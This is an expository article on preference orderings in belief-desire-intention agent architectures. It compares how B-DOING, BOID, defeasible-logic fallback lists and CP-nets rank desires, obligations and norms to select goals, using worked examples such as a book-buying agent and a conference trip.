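# Ranking desires, obligations and norms to decide which goals an agent adopts

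## Desires, obligations, norms and the goals they compete to produce

In computer science, as in philosophy, an agent is a person or program that acts on its own account. It takes in information, tries to bring about certain outcomes, and chooses its actions accordingly. Most agents have more reasons to act than they can act on. Someone may want a quiet weekend, have promised a colleague a finished paper, and belong to a family in which everybody comes to Sunday lunch. People usually handle such conflicts without a fixed method, but the designer of an artificial agent has to decide in advance how the program should handle them. One long-standing proposal is to give the agent a preference ordering, which ranks its competing motives (desires, obligations and norms) to determine which become goals. The proposal draws on logic, economics and the philosophy of practical reasoning, and much of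 the work on it starts from the belief-desire-intention model of agents.

### The belief-desire-intention model

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s on how people plan. It divides an agent's state into beliefs (what the agent takes to be true, perhaps wrongly), desires (what it would like to do or bring about) and intentions (what it has selected and committed to). Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe these as the informational, motivational and deliberative parts of the system. Their running example is air traffic control, and their OASIS system was then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system might have to land two aircraft at different set times and keep runway throughput as high as possible. It may be unable to do all of these, and the wind can change while it is still calculating.

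Storing intentions lets an agent carry out its plans by default and reconsider them only when something significant changes. If it reconsidered everything at every step, it would lose time it needs for acting, and if it never reconsidered, it would continue with plans that no longer made sense. The designer decides how readily the agent reconsiders. Rao and Georgeff's "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and their "open-minded" agent also does so when its desires change.

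Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The agent senses its surroundings, revises its beliefs, generates options based on its beliefs and current intentions, filters the options, and makes plans for those that remain. Desires can conflict with one another, but the intentions that the agent adopts must be consistent, so the agent has to resolve any conflicts somewhere between the two. That part of the cycle has had little attention, at least from people who build agents with learned components. Agiollo and Omicini found 62 works that apply machine learning to planning, three that apply it to filtering options, and none that apply it to generating them. They suspect that learned models are still too unreliable to generate options.

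### Why desires cannot simply be goals

The older, purely logical work has a gap in the same place, though it is harder to see. Rao and Georgeff remark in a footnote that desires may be mutually incompatible, but a few pages later they adopt axioms that require desires to be consistent. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) complain that desires have always been "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity" and note that other formal treatments also mention desires but then model goals.

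Two axioms cause the trouble. Write G(φ) for "the agent has φ as a goal".

- Axiom D: G(φ) → ¬G(¬φ). An agent with φ as a goal does not also have the opposite of φ as a goal.
- Axiom K: (G(φ) ∧ G(φ → ψ)) → G(ψ). Goals are closed under implication.

K and D are both tolerable for goals, although K has a known flaw. In a common variant of K, the agent need only believe that φ leads to ψ, so a patient who has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that pain is inevitable also has pain as a goal. D fails for desires because people do want incompatible things. But if an agent keeps K without D and desires both φ and ¬φ, it desires everything, because anything follows from a contradiction.

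The K axiom gives implausible results even when desires are compatible. From a desire to spend time with the family and a desire to finish a paper, it derives a desire to do both at once, which hardly anybody has. Dignum and colleagues suggest describing desires as states to be in (having spent time with the family, having finished the paper), so that one can follow the other. They also mention sorting contradictory desires into separate contexts and requiring consistency only within each. These repairs partly work, but they leave a very weak logic of desire. Desires are also only loosely connected to the rest of the model. A person can desire what she believes impossible, desire to insult her boss without ever intending to, and intend to work all weekend without desiring to.

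Goals have to be achievable, both individually and together. Dignum and colleagues therefore put a separate step, goal generation, between motives and goals in their B-DOING design (beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals). In this step, the agent weighs its motives against its beliefs and existing goals, and decides which new goals are realistic, valuable and urgent enough to adopt. If a new goal conflicts with an existing one, the agent can reject the new goal or drop the old one. It looks for ways to achieve its goals and forms intentions only after this step.

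Storing motives separately from adopted goals may not be worthwhile for an agent that has only its own desires, since a designer could delete the unachievable ones and treat the rest as goals with little loss. The separation is much more useful when some motives come from outside. An agent may then pursue something it does not want because it has an obligation to somebody, and the designer can see which motive overrode which. Recent designs built on generative models also separate candidate goals from adopted ones. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends "adoption filters", explicit checks such as a feasibility test or a human's approval, which a candidate goal must pass before the agent commits to it. The generative model can propose goals, but rules outside it control which ones are adopted.

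### The motives defined

Dignum and colleagues treat a *desire* as a motive that arises within the agent. It may conflict with the agent's other desires, and it may be unachievable, whether or not the agent knows this.

An *obligation* is a motive owed to a particular other party. Agents mostly bring obligations on themselves, by making a promise, agreeing to a request or placing an order. Defaulting carries a penalty, which can range from brief, minor damage to the agent's reputation to expulsion from an organisation. Because the agent knows the penalty in advance, it keeps some freedom to default and accept the consequences.

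A *norm* is a standing rule that applies to an agent because of its group or role. University lecturers, for example, must follow rules that do not apply to their students. Norms last longer than obligations and are more abstract. They also help other people predict what a norm-following agent will do and plan around it.

A *goal* is an outcome the agent has adopted to pursue, and the agent's goals must be jointly consistent. An *intention* is a goal or plan the agent is already committed to.

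The line between obligation and norm is rough. Dignum and colleagues call their distinctions "relatively crude" and offer the two as samples from a spectrum of outside influence. They concede that a norm can often be treated as a standing obligation towards a set of people. One of their examples of an obligation also resembles a norm. A team member who discovers that the team's joint goal is out of reach ought to tell the others promptly. The member need not have promised this to anyone, and the duty seems to come with membership, which is how they characterise norms.

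In their tidier notation, an obligation is labelled with the agent that owes it, the party it is owed to and the society that enforces the penalty, whereas a norm is labelled only with the society. An agent cannot owe the same party two contradictory obligations, but it may owe Bill one thing and Chris the opposite. The most workable test for telling an obligation from a norm is probably whether the duty is owed to a named party. The distinction matters because, if a designer ranks all obligations above all norms, the team member will behave differently depending on whether the duty to report is classed as an obligation or a norm.

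### Three debts and one book

In Dignum and colleagues' main example, the motives conflict. A user asks a personal software agent to buy a particular book as cheaply as possible. The agent finds it at Amazon for $40 and in an eBay auction, where it decides to bid $35 with no guarantee of winning. It also sends a request to a book broker called El Cheapo and commits itself to buy if the broker can negotiate a price under $30. El Cheapo searches for some time without result. The user then says the book must arrive by next Monday, and the agent promptly orders from Amazon to be safe.

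At that moment the $35 bid wins. Before the agent can cancel the request to El Cheapo, the broker reports that a discounter near the user's home will sell the book for $28. The agent now has three obligations, but the user needs only one copy and can spend at most $50. The two cheapest purchases would total $63, so the agent can honour only one obligation.

| Supplier | Price owed | What default costs | Total outlay if the agent pays this supplier |
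|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | A $10 cancellation fee, which Amazon may waive for a regular customer | $40 |
| eBay | $35 | Damage to the user's public reputation, no fee | $45, or $35 if Amazon waives the fee |
| El Cheapo | $28 | Some hassle, and a loss of reputation that only El Cheapo sees | $38, or $28 if Amazon waives the fee |

When Dignum and colleagues rank the obligations by penalty, paying Amazon comes first because it is the only one where default costs money. They don't explain why a $10 fee should count as worse than a public loss of reputation, and another agent might well weigh the two differently.

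Under the norms, paying eBay comes first. The first norm is that an agent should fulfil all its commitments when it can. The second is that public commitments take priority when commitments conflict, because the loss of public reputation does the most social harm. Since the second norm settles conflicts among obligations, the norms in this example apply directly to the debts rather than adding separate demands.

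Paying El Cheapo ranks first on desires because it is the cheapest option, at $38 against $40, even with Amazon's fee included. The most expensive option is eBay if the fee applies and Amazon if it is waived. The Monday deadline plays no further part in the analysis, although it was the reason for the Amazon order. If the user's desire for prompt delivery counted alongside the desire to save money, El Cheapo's first place would also depend on how soon somebody could collect the book.

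So desires, obligations and norms each put a different supplier first. Which debt the agent should pay depends on how it combines these rankings, and perhaps also on whether the user expects to deal with the suppliers again.

The same structure appears when the stakes are higher. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a simulated rescue vehicle whose user has assigned it to rescue a victim named John. The direct route crosses hazardous cells, and driving through them violates a norm. A second victim, Sheila, is close enough to be worth a detour. An agent that pursues only the higher rescue total detours to Sheila and misses John's deadline. Adding the norm against hazards makes the vehicle take a safer road to Sheila, but it still misses John's deadline. It rescues John in time only if it also checks, before any detour, that it can still keep its commitment to him.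 The paper represents the norm as a preference relation over states of the world, in which a state that avoids the hazard ranks above an otherwise equivalent state that does not.

### What a preference ordering is

A preference ordering is a relation that determines which of two items ranks higher. The items might be outcomes, rules or classes of motive. The notation below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which builds everything from one relation, A ≽ B, read as "A is at least as good as B". If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, A is strictly preferred, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the two are tied, written A ~ B. If neither holds, there is a gap between them.

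An ordering is *complete* if, for any A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. It is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. It is *acyclic* if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start, as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would.

Ranking the three suppliers by total outlay has all of these properties because dollar amounts have them. Rankings that do not come from a single number may lack some of them, and transitivity in particular is disputed. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups ranks each adjacent pair as tied, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

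Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Every transitive ordering is acyclic, but an ordering with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and no preference between A and C is acyclic without being transitive. Acyclicity is enough for many purposes. If an agent starts from any option in a finite set and repeatedly moves to a strictly preferred one, it never revisits an option unless there is a cycle. Without cycles, it must therefore stop at an option to which no other is preferred.

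An option is *maximal* if no other available option is better than it. A *best* option must also be at least as good as every other available option. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls a best option "optimal" and explains the difference with three options, x, y and z. Both x and y are better than z, but neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. Then x and y are both maximal, and there is no best option.

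The book example takes this shape if we change it so that the agent ranks the suppliers by penalties alone and regards the hassle at El Cheapo as the least of the three penalties. Paying El Cheapo incurs the other two, the $10 fee and the public loss of reputation, so it ranks below paying Amazon and paying eBay. To rank those two options, the agent has to compare the loss of reputation with the fee. If it cannot, there is a gap, and both options are maximal but neither is best. If it judges the two penalties equal, there is a tie, and both options are best.

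A small change in the fee distinguishes the tie from the gap. If Amazon cuts the fee from $10 to $9, paying eBay becomes slightly more attractive. The new eBay option is better than the old one, which was exactly as good as paying Amazon, so in a transitive ordering it is also better than paying Amazon, and the tie is broken. The gap may well remain, because an agent that could not weigh a public loss of reputation against $10 will probably find it no easier to weigh it against $9.

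## Deciding what the ordering ranks: outcomes or rules

Before designers can write a preference ordering, they have to decide whether it ranks outcomes or rules. Outcomes are whole states of the world that the agent might bring about. Rules express the agent's motives, such as "if I have ordered something, I pay for it". Ranking outcomes makes sense because the agent will have to live with them, but whoever supplies the ranking usually has far more outcomes to order than rules.

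### Ranking states of the world

In the B-DOING model, desires, norms and obligations each produce an ordering of possible states. Dignum and colleagues place one general condition on the ordering that comes from desires. Write Sat(v) for the set of the agent's present desires that state v satisfies. Then:

If Sat(v) ⊊ Sat(u), then u ≻ v.

u ranks above v if it satisfies every desire that v satisfies and at least one more. The ordering is specific to one agent at one moment, because desires change.

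For the person who wants to have spent time with the family and finished a paper, the condition ranks doing both above doing only one, which ranks above doing neither. But it does not rank a weekend with the family against a weekend that finishes the paper, because each satisfies a desire that the other does not. Any further constraints depend on the domain, so the designer has to add them.

The share of pairs left unranked grows quickly with the number of desires. Two independent desires give four kinds of state and six pairs, and the condition ranks five of them. Ten independent desires give 1,024 kinds of state and 523,776 pairs, and the condition ranks 58,025 of them, or about 11%.

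Where the condition applies, it is rather bold, because only desires count. For example, a weekend in which the person sees her family, finishes the paper and loses the house in a fire ranks above one in which she only finishes the paper, unless an intact house is also one of her desires.

For norms, Dignum and colleagues give each state w a social worth, SW(w, x), for each society x. It includes the benefit to members and the less tangible benefit of holding the group together. Their example is a school working bee, where people do a job for the school. Each person puts in some effort, the school gets the work, and the community becomes closer, which would happen less if everyone gave money instead. For obligations, PW(w, a, b, x) is the severity of the punishment that society x enforces on agent a in state w for defaulting on b. States with less severe punishment rank higher.

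A conditional norm, N_x(p | q), means that in society x, p should hold when q holds. Its definition has two parts:

N_x(p | q) ≡ ((p ∧ q) ≻_x (¬p ∧ q)) ∧ Id_x(p | q)

The part before the central ∧ requires that, among possible states where q holds, a state that breaks the norm is never at least as good for the society as a state that keeps it. The Id part (for "ideal") requires that the best states where q holds all satisfy p. In the book example, q could be that the agent owes eBay $35, and p could be that paying eBay is one of its goals. An obligation is defined the same way, but with the cost of punishment in place of social worth.

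Under this definition, social worth cannot be a single number if a society has two independent norms. Suppose a university has two such norms for lecturers, to mark essays on time and to hold office hours. Compare a lecturer who only marks with one who only holds office hours. The essay norm implies that the office-hours state is not at least as good as the marking state, and the office-hours norm implies that the marking state is not at least as good as the office-hours state. The two states must therefore be incomparable, but one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. The same problem arises when an agent has two independent obligations to the same party and the designer measures every penalty in dollars.

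Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, had already found a similar problem with desires. They prove that if desiring p means that every state with p is at least as good as every state without it, an agent with several independent desires distinguishes only total success, partial success and total failure. For example, satisfying nine desires out of ten ranks equal to satisfying one.

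Their remedy is to compare p with not-p only between states that are alike in all other respects. The lecturer who only marks then ranks at least as high as an otherwise identical lecturer who does neither job, and the definition does not require comparing marking with office hours. It allows trade-offs but does not determine how to make them. Doyle and colleagues prove that a set of such desires is compatible with ranking any two states either way, unless one state is the other with some desires unsatisfied.

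### Ranking rules and comparing what fails

In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre start from ranked rules. A desire rule x ⇒ y means that the agent desires y in context x. The BOID architecture (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) uses the same format. The designer ranks each agent's desire rules without ties. Separate belief rules predict the effects of each decision.

An order of single rules does not yet compare decisions, since a decision may fail several rules at once. Dastani and van der Torre therefore lift the order from rules to sets of rules. For two sets D′ and D″:

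A set of rules D′ ranks at least as high as a set D″ (D′ ≽ D″) if, for every rule d″ in D″ but not in D′, there is a higher-ranked rule d′ in D′ but not in D″ (d′ > d″).

D′ ranks strictly higher than D″ if D′ ≽ D″ holds and D″ ≽ D′ does not. (The printed version of the strict clause omits the "not".) The agent uses this test to compare the sets of rules that each decision leaves *unreached*. A rule is unreached if the decision's expected consequences include x but not y. Unreached rules are failures, so the decision with the higher-ranked set is worse.

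Suppose an agent is planning a dinner and has four rules, with 4 as the highest rank.

| Rank | Rule | Dinner A | Dinner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | If a guest is allergic to nuts, the meal contains no nuts | Fails | Reached |
| 3 | If the guests come at seven, dinner is ready at seven | Reached | Fails |
| 2 | If a guest dislikes fish, the meal contains no fish | Reached | Fails |
| 1 | Dinner costs less than $20 | Reached | Fails |

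Dinner A fails the rules in {4}, and dinner B fails those in {3, 2, 1}. Rule 4 ranks above each of the other three, so {4} ≽ {3, 2, 1}. The reverse does not hold, because none of those three ranks above rule 4. Dinner A is therefore worse, even though it fails only one rule and dinner B fails three.

In general, the agent can find the highest-ranked rule that only one of the two decisions fails, and reject that decision. Giving the four rules weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding up the weights of the rules each decision fails would produce the same choices, because each weight is more than the sum of the smaller ones.

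This is the right result for the nut allergy, because a prompt, cheap meal does not make up for poisoning a guest, however many lesser rules it satisfies. Using *unreached* rules also makes the agent cautious. If it cannot establish whether the meal contains nuts, rule 4 counts against the meal just as it would if the meal were known to contain them.

Suppose none of the guests has an allergy. Rule 4 no longer applies, and punctuality becomes the highest-ranked rule that does. A good dinner that is five minutes late and within budget now ranks below a punctual one that costs $60 and consists of the fish a guest dislikes. Most hosts would choose the late dinner. The method gives the wrong answer because the rules are of similar importance and the punctuality rule counts as broken whether dinner is five minutes or two hours late. The method suits requirements that no lower-ranked rule can compensate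 for, but it handles ordinary trade-offs poorly.

An agent can also avoid violating a conditional rule by preventing its condition from holding, which the designer may not have intended. If the agent controls the guest list, it can stop rule 4 from applying by not inviting the guest with the allergy. In one of Dastani and van der Torre's examples, an agent desires b but has a higher-ranked desire for p if b holds, and it cannot achieve p, so it does better not to bring about b. They describe such behaviour with *negative goals*, which are conditions the agent avoids, alongside the positive goals it achieves, and prove that any feasible decision can be described in terms of these two kinds of goal. A designer who does not want "keep the allergic guest away" among the negative goals needs to add a rule about invitations and rank it high enough to affect the decision.

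### Fallback lists inside a rule

A plain rule gives no guidance about what to do once it has failed. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, in *Preferences of Agents in Defeasible Logic*, add that guidance by putting an ordered list in the rule's conclusion. One of their examples is:

order ⇒ pay ⊗ pay interest

An agent that has placed an order is obliged to pay, and if it does not, it is obliged to pay interest. This list of obligations replaces two ordinary rules, one that applies when the agent has ordered and another that applies when it has ordered but not paid.

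It also allows degrees of violation. An agent that pays on time scores 0, one that fails to pay scores 1, and one that also fails to pay the interest scores 2. The designer can then limit how many violations an agent may accept to reach a goal. But the score only counts steps down a list, so failing to pay for a paperback and failing to avoid a car crash would both score 1 if each obligation came first on its own list.

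Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, go further and derive an agent's desires, goals and intentions from the same lists, which they write with ⊙. Their example is Alice's Saturday afternoon:

Saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film

Suppose that John is away and, to extend the example, a quarantine forbids visits to her parents.

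| Term in the paper | How the agent finds it | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Every item on the list, unless a stronger rule supports its opposite | All three |
| Goal | The first desire on the list | Visit John |
| Intention | The first item that her beliefs do not rule out | Visit her parents |
| Social intention | The first item that neither her beliefs nor a norm rules out | Watch a film |

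B-DOING uses the word "goal" differently. A B-DOING goal must be achievable, whereas Alice has the "goal" of visiting John even though he is away. The social intention is closer to what a norm-following B-DOING agent would adopt.

Lists can conflict, so the designer has to rank some rules against each other. Suppose John is at home but sick, and a different rule gives "do not visit John ⊙ make it a short visit". If Alice ranks the Saturday rule higher, she visits John but follows the second item on the sickness list and keeps the visit short. A plain ranking of rules would have discarded the sickness rule, but here its second choice still affects what she does.

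### Preferences with everything else held equal

A CP-net (conditional *ceteris paribus* preference network) ranks outcomes through statements about single features instead of ranking them one by one. Each statement holds when everything else is equal and has the form u : x ≻ x′. It means that, given u, any outcome with x ranks above the otherwise identical outcome with x′. Formally, sux ≻ sux′ for every setting s of the remaining features.

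Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, use such statements to let an agent make a vague goal specific. Their agent has the goal of ordering a meal from two soups, two main courses and two wines. At a French restaurant it prefers fish to meat. With meat it prefers fish soup, and with fish it prefers vegetable soup. It prefers red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup.

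These statements can rank meals that none of them compares directly. Start with vegetable soup, meat and red wine:

1. The main course is meat, so changing to fish soup is an improvement.
2. The soup is now fish, so changing to white wine is an improvement.
3. The restaurant is French, so changing the meat to fish is an improvement.

The agent therefore ranks the meal of fish soup, fish and white wine above the original meal, although the two have no course in common. Changing the soup to vegetable and then the wine to red gives the only meal with no other ranked above it, and the agent orders that meal.

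The published program finds this meal by checking, for each available meal, whether any single statement ranks another available meal above it. This works when all eight meals are on offer, because every beaten meal has a better one that differs in only one course. If the kitchen had only the first and fourth meals in the chain left, no single statement would compare them, and the program would treat both as unbeaten. To rank them correctly, the designer would have to make the program follow chains through meals that are no longer available.

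Preferences can also be about goals themselves. *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2019) uses "!g > not !g : c" for a preference to adopt goal g rather than avoid it when c holds. Before the agent runs, the method works out which other goals each plan will or might involve. It compares the results and rewrites the program so that the agent tries better plans first. The agent stays fast because it does not have to reason about preferences while acting.

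Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that can plan to drive or to fly. When travelling, it prefers not to make reservations, and it also prefers to pay online. Driving needs no reservation, while flying needs one but allows online payment. They conclude that the agent should try driving first. The preferences they list do not seem to imply this, because each plan is better in one respect and no series of single improvements leads from either outcome to the other. Their method assumes that the preferences rank all the plans. They leave partial orderings to future work, in which the agent might ask the user to decide.

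### Information, computing cost and explanation

Ranking outcomes takes a great deal of information. Twenty yes-or-no facts describe 1,048,576 possible states, too many to rank by hand. A designer can use a formula if the outcomes differ in something measurable, such as price. Otherwise, "other things equal" statements keep the work manageable but leave some outcomes unranked relative to each other. Ranking twenty rules takes only a list of twenty, but the list probably commits the designer to more than they intended. Under Dastani and van der Torre's lifting, the top rule outweighs the other nineteen together. Reproducing the list with weights that double at each rank would give the top rule 524,288 times the weight of the bottom one.

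A program can be slow even when its list of rules is short. Dastani and van der Torre's method compares every possible decision, and thirty yes-or-no choices allow more than a billion. They suggest working out candidate goals from the rules first, but this can miss goals when the agent needs to consider the effects of its own actions. Fallback lists take much less computation. Governatori and colleagues prove that their agent can reach its conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. For Mohajeriparizi and colleagues' agent, the worst-case time grows with n × m², where n is the number of preference statements and m is the number of outcomes. This takes little time for eight meals, but ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes and about a million comparisons for each statement.

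An agent that ranks rules can explain its choices more easily afterwards. It can name the highest rule on which two options differed, and an agent with a fallback list can report why it rejected each earlier item. An agent that ranks outcomes by a score can give the score, but this helps only if the user understands where it came from. CP-net statements are closer to how people talk about preferences. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues point out that most BDI platforms hide preferences in the order of the programmer's plans, so a reader cannot see the reason for a choice or change the preferences separately from the plans. Governatori and colleagues concede that translating rules from ordinary language into their logic is notoriously hard, but they think it is worth the effort because businesses already describe much of their work in rules.

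Designers are often given obligations and norms as rules, so it is usually easier to start by ranking those rules. Desires about money or time come in degrees, so they fit better in a ranking of outcomes. The book-buying agent needs both kinds of ranking. Its norm of putting public commitments first is already a rule, but a rule that the book must cost less than $50 doesn't distinguish between paying $38 and paying $40.

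## Ranking the sources and generating goals step by step

A designer who ranks rules one at a time has to place every new rule among all the old ones. Ranking the sources instead, so that, for example, every obligation outranks every desire, avoids most of that work. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) take this approach in *The BOID Architecture*, which they designed for an agent with more input than it can act on. The agent's main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow, and a separate planning component works out how to follow them.

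### The BOID procedure

BOID stores beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires as four sets of rules. In the obligation set, a → b means that if a holds, the agent ought to bring about b; in the belief set, it means that the agent then expects b. The sign ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds, so ⊤ → b has no real precondition. Every rule is a default, meaning it holds unless something contradicts it. Observations are not defaults, and no rule can override them.

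The agent starts with a set E that contains only its observations, and adds conclusions to it. A rule a → b applies to E if it passes three tests:

- a follows from E.
- b does not already follow from E.
- ¬b does not follow from E.

The second test keeps the agent from applying the same rule forever. The third settles conflicts. Once E contains b, no rule can add ¬b, and the agent never removes anything from E, so whichever rule goes first wins. Priorities therefore only have to fix the order in which the rules go. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, give each rule a number and apply the highest number first, whereas the 2001 paper starts with the lowest. If several applicable rules share the highest number, the agent makes one copy of E for each of them and continues with all the copies:

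```
candidates := { observations }        (a collection holding one set)
repeat
    previous   := candidates
    candidates := { }
    for each set E in previous
        R := the rules that apply to E
        if R is empty
            put E in candidates
        else
            for each rule a → b in R with the highest priority
                put E ∪ {b} in candidates
until candidates = previous
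```

Each set left at the end is a candidate goal set. It also contains the observations and whatever the agent expects to follow from its goals.

With n rules, the loop ends after at most n + 1 passes, because no rule can apply twice to the same set. If every rule has its own number, the loop produces only one candidate goal set. Ties can produce many more, and ten unrelated conflicts, each between two tied rules, give 1,024 sets. Broersen and colleagues accept that in practice an agent will calculate only as much as its resources allow.

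### A conference trip under three settings

In Dastani and van der Torre's example, an agent intends to go to a conference in Washington. It is obliged to take a cheap room and would like to stay close to the conference site, but it believes that no cheap room is close.

| Priority | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Belief | Washington and cheap room → not close |
| 4 | Belief | Washington and close → not a cheap room |
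| 3 | Intention | ⊤ → Washington |
| 2 | Obligation | Washington → cheap room |
| 1 | Desire | Washington → close |

(The paper prints 3 beside the desire and 1 beside the intention. Those numbers would produce the opposite of the result it describes, so the table follows its text.)

The agent has no observations, so it starts with an empty set.

1. Only the intention applies, because every other rule needs the agent to be going to Washington. The set becomes {Washington}.
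2. The obligation and the desire now both apply. The obligation has the higher number, which gives {Washington, cheap room}.
3. The first belief rule applies, and so does the desire. The belief goes first, which gives {Washington, cheap room, not close}.
4. "Not close" blocks the desire. No rule applies, and the agent stops.

Step 3 shows why the agent returns to its beliefs after each new goal. If it had added both the obligation and the desire before consulting its beliefs, it would have looked for a cheap room next to the conference site.

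If the obligation and the desire swap numbers, the agent adds "close" in step 2. The second belief rule then adds "not a cheap room", which blocks the obligation. If the two have the same number, step 2 produces two copies of the set, and each grows separately.

| Priorities | Candidate goal sets |
|---|---|
| Obligation 2, desire 1 | {Washington, cheap room, not close} |
| Desire 2, obligation 1 | {Washington, close, not a cheap room} |
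| Both 1 | Both of the above |

In the third case the agent still has to choose, and BOID gives that job to a separate selection step.

### Agent types

An agent type is a set of constraints on the priorities. The simplest constraint requires every rule from one source to outrank every rule from another, as in O ≻ D for obligations over desires. Four sources allow twelve such constraints, which give twelve primitive types. A designer can combine compatible constraints into narrower types until every source has its place. There are twenty-four of these complete types, each named by its initials in order. The conference agent above is of type BIOD, and swapping its obligation and desire makes it BIDO. (BOID is therefore the name of one complete type as well as of the architecture.)

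Beliefs come first in six of the twenty-four types, and Broersen and colleagues call these six realistic. Three small conflicts, adapted from their examples, are enough to tell the six apart.

| Type | Wants to smoke in an office where it must not | Intends to catch a plane, wants a nap | Intends to go to the cinema, ought to visit its mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Does not smoke | Plane | Cinema |
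| BIDO | Smokes | Plane | Cinema |
| BOID | Does not smoke | Plane | Mother |
| BODI | Does not smoke | Nap | Mother |
| BDIO | Smokes | Nap | Cinema |
| BDOI | Smokes | Nap | Mother |

Three two-way conflicts can be resolved in eight ways, but the table has only six because the other two would require a cyclic ranking. For example, an agent that refrains from smoking, takes the nap and goes to the cinema would rank obligations above desires, desires above intentions, and intentions above obligations.

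The agents that do not smoke are *social* (O ≻ D), and the others are *selfish* (D ≻ O). The definition of *stable* is less settled. In the 2001 paper, a stable agent ranks its intentions above both desires and obligations, so only BIOD and BIDO qualify. Dastani and van der Torre require only that intentions outrank desires, so BOID also qualifies.

A type does not have to rank every source against every other. Dastani and van der Torre arrange the realistic types in a lattice. The type at the bottom requires only that beliefs come first. Above it are six types with one further constraint, six with two, and the six complete ones. They describe a man who ought to settle a debt, wants a holiday and intends to go to a conference, but can afford only one of these. He pays the debt, but when he is in the same position some time later, he chooses the conference. He takes the holiday only after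 the conference is cancelled and his mother offers to pay what he owes. His type ranks obligations and intentions above desires but does not rank them against each other. His friend in the same position tries to book the holiday, finds everything sold out, and goes to the conference without paying the debt, so the friend's type is BDIO.

Broersen and colleagues count fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each combination of the four sources. Four of these are conflicts within a single source, as when someone ought to be honest and ought to be polite but cannot be both. An agent type does not resolve these, because it only ranks the sources against each other. The designer must also rank the individual obligations or accept that the agent will produce two candidate goal sets.

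Dastani and van der Torre's main argument for types is that designers often don't know which situations an agent will meet, so they cannot specify what it should do in each one, but they can still decide that it should be social. This is a good argument when the designer is confident that one source should prevail even in unforeseen cases. That confidence is easiest to justify when the source is the agent's beliefs.

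### Why beliefs come first

Consider a worker who would like a long vacation. She believes that she cannot get time off, and that without time off there will be no vacation. Broersen and colleagues write this as three rules:

- Belief: ⊤ → no time off
- Belief: no time off → no vacation
- Desire: ⊤ → vacation

If beliefs go first, the result is {no time off, no vacation}, and the desire never applies. If the desire goes first, "vacation" enters the set and blocks the second belief. The agent ends up with {vacation, no time off} and starts planning a vacation it has no time to take. This is wishful thinking. Ranking obligations above beliefs leads to a similar error. An agent that ought to visit its mother-in-law this weekend but has no time to go would conclude that it is going.

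Some conflicts between a belief and a desire are only apparent. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of someone who believes that the fence is white and wants it to be green. The belief is about the fence now and the desire is about the fence later, so they don't conflict. But the designer has to write those times into the rules. Otherwise, an agent that ranks beliefs above desires would give up every desire to change anything, because what it wants is not yet true.

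The 2005 article also defines realism in a way that does not depend on BOID's procedure. The definition compares two runs of the agent. A belief rule is at work in a finished set if its condition and conclusion are both in that set. After the first run produces a finished set, the second run uses only some of the desires applied in the first, or none. For the agent to be realistic, the second run must be able to produce a set in which no additional belief rule is at work. In other words, having a desire must not stop a belief rule from being at work. The worker who puts her desire first fails this test because both of her belief rules are at work without the desire, but only the first is at work with it.

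Giving beliefs the highest priority does not prevent all wishful thinking, because a default rule only works from its condition to its conclusion. That is why the conference example needs two belief rules to express a single fact about hotels. Suppose the designer leaves out the one with priority 4, and the desire outranks the obligation. The agent first adds "close". Without a belief rule to infer that a close room will not be cheap, the obligation then adds "cheap room". The remaining belief rule would add "not close", but it is blocked because "close" is already in the set. The agent sets off for Washington expecting a cheap room near the conference. To prevent this, the designer can write every incompatibility in both directions, or store it with the observations, where no rule can override it.

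### Keeping norms apart from obligations

BOID puts norms in the same set as obligations. A designer who separates them, as the B-DOING model does, can choose among six fixed rankings of desires, obligations and norms. Dignum and colleagues call an agent *dutiful* if it ranks obligations over norms and norms over desires, *social* if it ranks norms first, and *hedonistic* if it ranks desires first.

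| Ranking | Name in Dignum and colleagues | Supplier paid in the book example | Corresponding BOID type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations ≻ norms ≻ desires | Dutiful | Amazon | Social |
| Obligations ≻ desires ≻ norms | None | Amazon | None |
| Norms ≻ obligations ≻ desires | Social | eBay | Social |
| Norms ≻ desires ≻ obligations | Social | eBay | None |
| Desires ≻ obligations ≻ norms | Hedonistic | El Cheapo | Selfish |
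| Desires ≻ norms ≻ obligations | Hedonistic | El Cheapo | Selfish |

In the book example, only the top source matters, because each source ranks a different supplier first. The lower sources matter when the top one does not settle the choice. Suppose a lecturer wants to go home early, but department rules require her to stay for office hours. She has not promised anybody that she will be there, so no obligation applies. If she is dutiful, she stays, because she ranks norms above desires. If she ranks obligations first, desires second and norms last, she goes home. This second type of person, who keeps every promise but ignores department rules, is probably familiar to most people, but Dignum and colleagues do not name it.

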